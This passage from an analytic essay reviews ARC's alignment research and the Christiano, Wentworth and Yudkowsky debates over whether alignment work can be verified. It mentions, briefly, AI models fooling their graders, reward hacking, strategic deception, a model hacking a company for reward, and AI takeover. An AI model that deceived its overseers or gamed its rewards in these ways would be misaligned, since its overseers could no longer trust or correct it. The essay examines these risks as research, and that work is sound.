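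They published the failure along with the paper. They also called the person-year they had spent a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. This was very good research practice, but the conjecture could fail this cleanly only because it was precise. The matching sampling principle still depends on the word "mechanistic", which has only an informal definition, and the researchers regard the counterexample as a minor setback for it. A sceptic might reasonably say that the most important part of the programme is also the hardest to refute.

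### Trained networks and anomalies

The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones, on which ARC has made much less progress. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended competitive estimates to several other mathematical problems, such as random logic puzzles, but none of these involves anything learned. In January, *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reported that the largest trained network ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. The random networks in Phase 2 of the contest have 16.8 million.

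Training makes the problem hard because it can produce particular departures from the bell curve that matter a great deal but that the present algorithm would ignore. In June 2026, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher described the intended solution in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would watch a network throughout training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and give this record to the estimator as advice. Inspecting the finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so well that its code reveals nothing more than running it would.

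According to the same account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. The researcher wrote that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Anomaly detection, the descendant of the diamond problem that most resembles the original, is in a worse state. It is meant to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, for instance by fooling its graders, and would deal with both deception and reward hacking. Nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it currently has no test. The researcher could not explain how it would work, doubted that anyone else at ARC could, and said that work on it was mostly on hold.

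### Christiano's bet and the objections to it

Christiano thinks ARC's plan is more likely to fail than to work. When he returned to lead ARC in 2026, he called its work the most promising single backup plan in case existing methods break down, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gave a 20–30% chance that this will happen before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC's plan requires that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that people can find these explanations without much more difficulty than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not.

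Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also calls the bet falsifiable, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

His argument for starting now is in some tension with his emphasis in 2022 on learning from failures. He wrote that he would no longer bet on the hope that watching current methods break will suggest how to fix them. A model that hacks a company to earn reward and one that tries to overthrow a government might differ only in scale, so researchers might learn little from the second failure that they had not learned from the first. He still thinks most alignment work should go toward understanding scientifically how models behave, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new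 methods such as ARC's.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that he was too generous to existing methods. The commenter asked how current methods could have a 70–80% chance of lasting until superhuman AI when Christiano had written that today's models are not aligned with what people intend. Christiano answered that a method can work in principle while developers apply it too badly to prevent a takeover, an outcome he considers fairly likely. He added that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

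The commenter was not satisfied, and argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique now in use has a real prospect of scaling. As evidence, the commenter said that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models, despite large differences in how much the companies invest in alignment. Christiano replied that he does count adjusting the training tasks as an existing technique, and that he probably gives such adjustments better odds of helping than the commenter does, but he didn't think it worth arguing the point there.

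## Who can recognise good alignment research

Christiano and his commenter had seen much of the same research but still disagreed about which methods are promising. According to Yudkowsky, the field has no reliable way to settle such arguments. Christiano's answer depends on his claim (disagreement 19) that good work is much easier to verify than to generate.

### Examples and counterexamples

When a reader of his reply asked for five or ten examples from different fields, Christiano answered that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, even in areas nobody has formalised. Machine-learning papers often contain too little data to judge, but reviewers can replicate the experiments or inspect the code. Software is easier to check than to write if the people checking it can run it, ask the programmer for explanations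 and insist on good tests. Physicists would find it far easier to confirm that general relativity explains their observations than to invent the theory, and anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works.

Christiano also listed philosophy, futurism and alignment ideas. He admitted there is less objective evidence in these areas, but the claim still seemed obviously true to him, particularly if authors have to justify their ideas convincingly. He knew that others had different intuitions and wasn't sure how to engage with them. So his evidence is weakest for alignment, the field in dispute. Most of his better examples come with a test, such as running the program, that alignment researchers often lack.

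John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that in most fields expertise is no easier to verify than to generate. He thinks most of the difficulty is in knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to. A customer can see that a program works but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand or modify it.

Another commenter brought up Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest, and then freed a colour for it by swapping two colours along a chain of connected countries. With five neighbours he sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap works alone, but doing both can give two adjacent countries the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which it fails. The valid part of Kempe's argument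 proves only that five colours are enough.

Kempe made an honest mistake in a field with unusually strict standards, and an author who means to deceive could presumably mislead readers more. Christiano doubts that deception changes much. He thinks that someone trying hard to make computer hardware that people will consider useful will usually make useful hardware. He thinks making hardware that only seems useful is possible but much harder, and that recognising a good argument that exposes the fake is easier than designing it. This is plausible for hardware, because buyers can test it before relying on it for anything important.

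### A program that halts and a pile of sand

In December 2022, Wentworth gave a precise counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks many people get the intuition that verification is easier from NP, roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to check. Guessing a password is hard, for example, but testing a guess is easy. Wentworth points out that anyone who looks only at problems with easily checked solutions will find that checking is easy.

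His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish instead of running forever. Generating one is trivial, since a program can just print a word and stop, but no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary program halts.

Christiano replied with an analogy about a pile of sand. Someone who wants a pile more than 6 inches tall can easily make one that is 12 inches tall. If a contractor delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it will take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. But the customer can skip the check and ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who has asked for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

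Alignment reviewers could adopt the same policy and accept only proposals they can see are sound. They would then reject some good work that is hard to explain, and they might find that nobody can supply a clearly sound alignment method.

Wentworth objected that an adversary would look for work that passes the customer's tests and also fools the customer, who then wouldn't know to send it back. He thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. He added that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review them if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either.

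Christiano granted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He thinks this is almost entirely because a defender has to search everywhere for a single flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. Once a critic points to the flaw, other people can check the criticism fairly easily, and AI systems could act as critics. Heawood's map was a criticism of this kind, since mathematicians who had missed Kempe's mistake could apply Kempe's steps to the map and see them fail. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to recognise even after someone has explained it. He had looked at entries in a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

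Wentworth replied that such vulnerabilities could be common without anyone noticing, because they would be hard to verify. He suggested that unreliable juries are an example of ordinary people failing to recognise good criticism. Christiano answered that in software, critics can prove that a system is vulnerable by attacking it.

That is a good answer for software, but it doesn't fully carry over to alignment, where the equivalent of a successful attack might be the catastrophe itself. Another commenter also pointed out that an AI can keep finding flaws for people to fix without showing them that none remain.

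### The argument over household goods

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argued that most of his differences with Christiano come from Christiano's belief that verification is generally easy. He expected that if he researched his keyboard, desk, refrigerator or another purchase in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. He expected people who delegate alignment research to AI to get similar results, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for.

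Several commenters thought Wentworth had changed the subject. One noted that people can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Replying to a similar point about chairs under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth described getting a sore neck at his desk. People adjust to an awkward screen without thinking, and when the pain comes later they have to work out the cause. He argued that buyers can easily check some properties of a chair, but not all the ones that matter to them.

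Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth had attacked the claim that verification is easy, while he was defending the claim that it is easier than generation. In his view, hidden defects in a refrigerator count against this claim only if making a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. He also argued that delegating alignment work to AIs doesn't depend much on either claim. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as they are and need to align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs are misaligned, more research by humans alone probably won't help much, and if they are aligned, people are better off with their help. Shah's argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. If people could stop that progress, they would have a strong reason to find out whether their AIs were aligned before relying on them.

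Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, said Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. According to Xu, Christiano thinks hiring, for example, is difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Xu also accused Wentworth of showing that some properties are hard to verify and then arguing as if most important ones were. Wentworth replied that he needed only one hard-to-verify property, provided that people would die without it. His examples included whether an AI is strategically deceptive and whether it understands "human" and "dead" as people do. Xu answered that developers could learn from the simpler deceptions they do catch, and could stop using a training process that produces them. Christiano, who was working for the US government by then, did not join the discussion.

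### How good reviewers need to be

Shah's distinction is correct, but reviewers can still be wrong too often even when checking a proposal is much easier than inventing one. Suppose 10 out of 100 alignment proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. They would accept 9 sound proposals and 18 unsound ones, so only a third of the accepted proposals would be sound.

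These reviewers are useful, because a proposal they accept is more than three times as likely to be sound as one picked at random. But two-thirds of the proposals they accept are wrong, so someone could fairly call the output mostly noise. Christiano's claim about verification and Yudkowsky's complaint about the field could therefore both be true. One success in three might satisfy a funder, but it should not satisfy a company deciding whether to switch on an AI that could overpower humanity.

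Accepting every sound proposal would barely help, since only 10 of the 28 accepted proposals would then be sound. Cutting false acceptances from 20% to 5% would help much more, because reviewers would accept 4.5 unsound proposals on average alongside the 9 sound ones, making about two in three sound. Adding a second reviewer with the original error rates would do slightly better, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Adding reviewers helps little when they share a blind spot, as Kempe's readers seem to have done.

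In mathematics, automated proof checking can remove most of this uncertainty. ARC's researchers did not have to trust the OpenAI model that refuted their conjecture in 2026, because the proof language Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Alignment claims mostly lack such a check because nobody can yet state them formally. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best for him by his long-term values. He could not verify it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. The claim "This system will never try to take power from people" has a similar problem, since researchers have no agreed formal definition of taking power and no complete model of the world in which it might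 happen.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, considers formal verification an important part of AI safety but warns against expecting too much of it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that software written explicitly by people, which is easier to verify, won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Developers will therefore still need another way to manage the risks of learned systems.

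### Whether only Yudkowsky could have written the list

If ordinary reviewers aren't reliable enough, the field might do better to defer to an exceptional one. In point 41, Yudkowsky suggests how to recognise such a person. He writes that finding and fixing the flaws in his list takes the same ability as writing the list before he did, and apparently nobody had done that. He concludes that others are unlikely to contribute much to the core of the problem.

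Christiano rejects this in disagreement 27. He thinks Yudkowsky's list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, so the fact that others didn't write one shows only that they had different priorities. In his view, its choice of important ideas reflects Yudkowsky's personal focus, and its main contribution is to collect points that people had already made. He says ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the list's roughly 20 technical ones. He thinks about half of the ten overlap with the list and the others are, if anything, more important.

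One overlapping difficulty is that people make mistakes when they grade an AI's answers, so an AI trained on their grades eventually learns the mistakes too. Yudkowsky makes much the same argument in his point 20, that human raters err in predictable ways and that an AI can learn those errors along with what people want. Christiano's next difficulty is behind ARC's human simulator, which can arise even if the graders make no mistakes in training.

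Another of the ten is much more specific than anything in Yudkowsky's list. Developers might penalise slow answers in the hope that honesty is the quickest strategy. But if the AI has to search for a strategy, and the search takes up most of the time, a strategy that answers slowly may be quicker overall because it is quicker to find. The penalty would then fail to favour honesty. In point 16, Yudkowsky warns more generally that training an AI towards a goal need not make it pursue that goal.

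ARC published its report six months before Yudkowsky's list, so its researchers were not responding to it. This is good evidence that other people could identify dangers of this kind, but weaker evidence that they could have done so without Yudkowsky, whose earlier writing had influenced much of the field. Christiano was also comparing his own organisation's work with a rival's, using ten examples he said came off the top of his head.

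Some readers of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* shared Christiano's view. One knew of no other field with such a test, and noted that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently. The same reader had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky that resembled Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why it had stayed private, and suggested that people might be afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did. If so, fear as well as lack of ability would help explain why such documents are scarce.

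### Intuition and track records

Yudkowsky could still be a better judge than he can prove. An experienced engineer may distrust a design before working out what is wrong with it, and Wentworth's argument suggests that outsiders will often fail to recognise such expertise. Christiano accepts that good intuition exists, but he expects that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from 20 years of evidence, they will help him predict better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to forecast the answers to any questions Yudkowsky thought would show this.

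If the intuitions come from reasoning instead, Christiano wants to see the reasoning. He compares this to two mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is true. Both may have developed excellent intuition by proving similar theorems, but they settle the disagreement with a proof.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, largely agreed with Christiano. Yudkowsky had often told him how hard these ideas were to explain, and Ngo thought someone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found it easier. He still credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but doubted that such abstract intuitions could show whether a particular solution would work, because that may depend on details they leave out.

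Christiano cites two poor forecasts that Yudkowsky made about how science works. Yudkowsky expected physicists to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and he thought real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. But Yudkowsky did better on a question they publicly disagreed about. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability, so it should shift the odds between the two forecasters by at least a factor of two in his favour. This is real but modest evidence, and it concerns the speed of AI progress, not the quality of alignment research.

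Kosoy's point about overlooked factors is a partial defence of Yudkowsky. If only a narrow range of designs is safe, a pessimist doesn't need to predict which factor will cause the failure. But this does not show that Yudkowsky can pick out good methods better than others can.

### Two partial tests

In June 2022, in the post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky challenged readers to write a better list of principles for a corrigible AI than the one he was drafting for a work of fiction, before he published his. He said he didn't really believe in such tests, since he would fail many that other people based on what they found easy. Readers posted their own lists, but there was no agreed way to score them. The challenge also tested whether people could produce principles Yudkowsky would value, while point 38 is about whether they can recognise progress.

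Two months later, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions on each point in his original list. They broadly agreed with several of his technical arguments, including that training can produce an AI with unintended goals. Most did not think people had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. All eight had read the list first, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have thought of its points on their own. They often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied, and their single rating for each point combined the two judgements.
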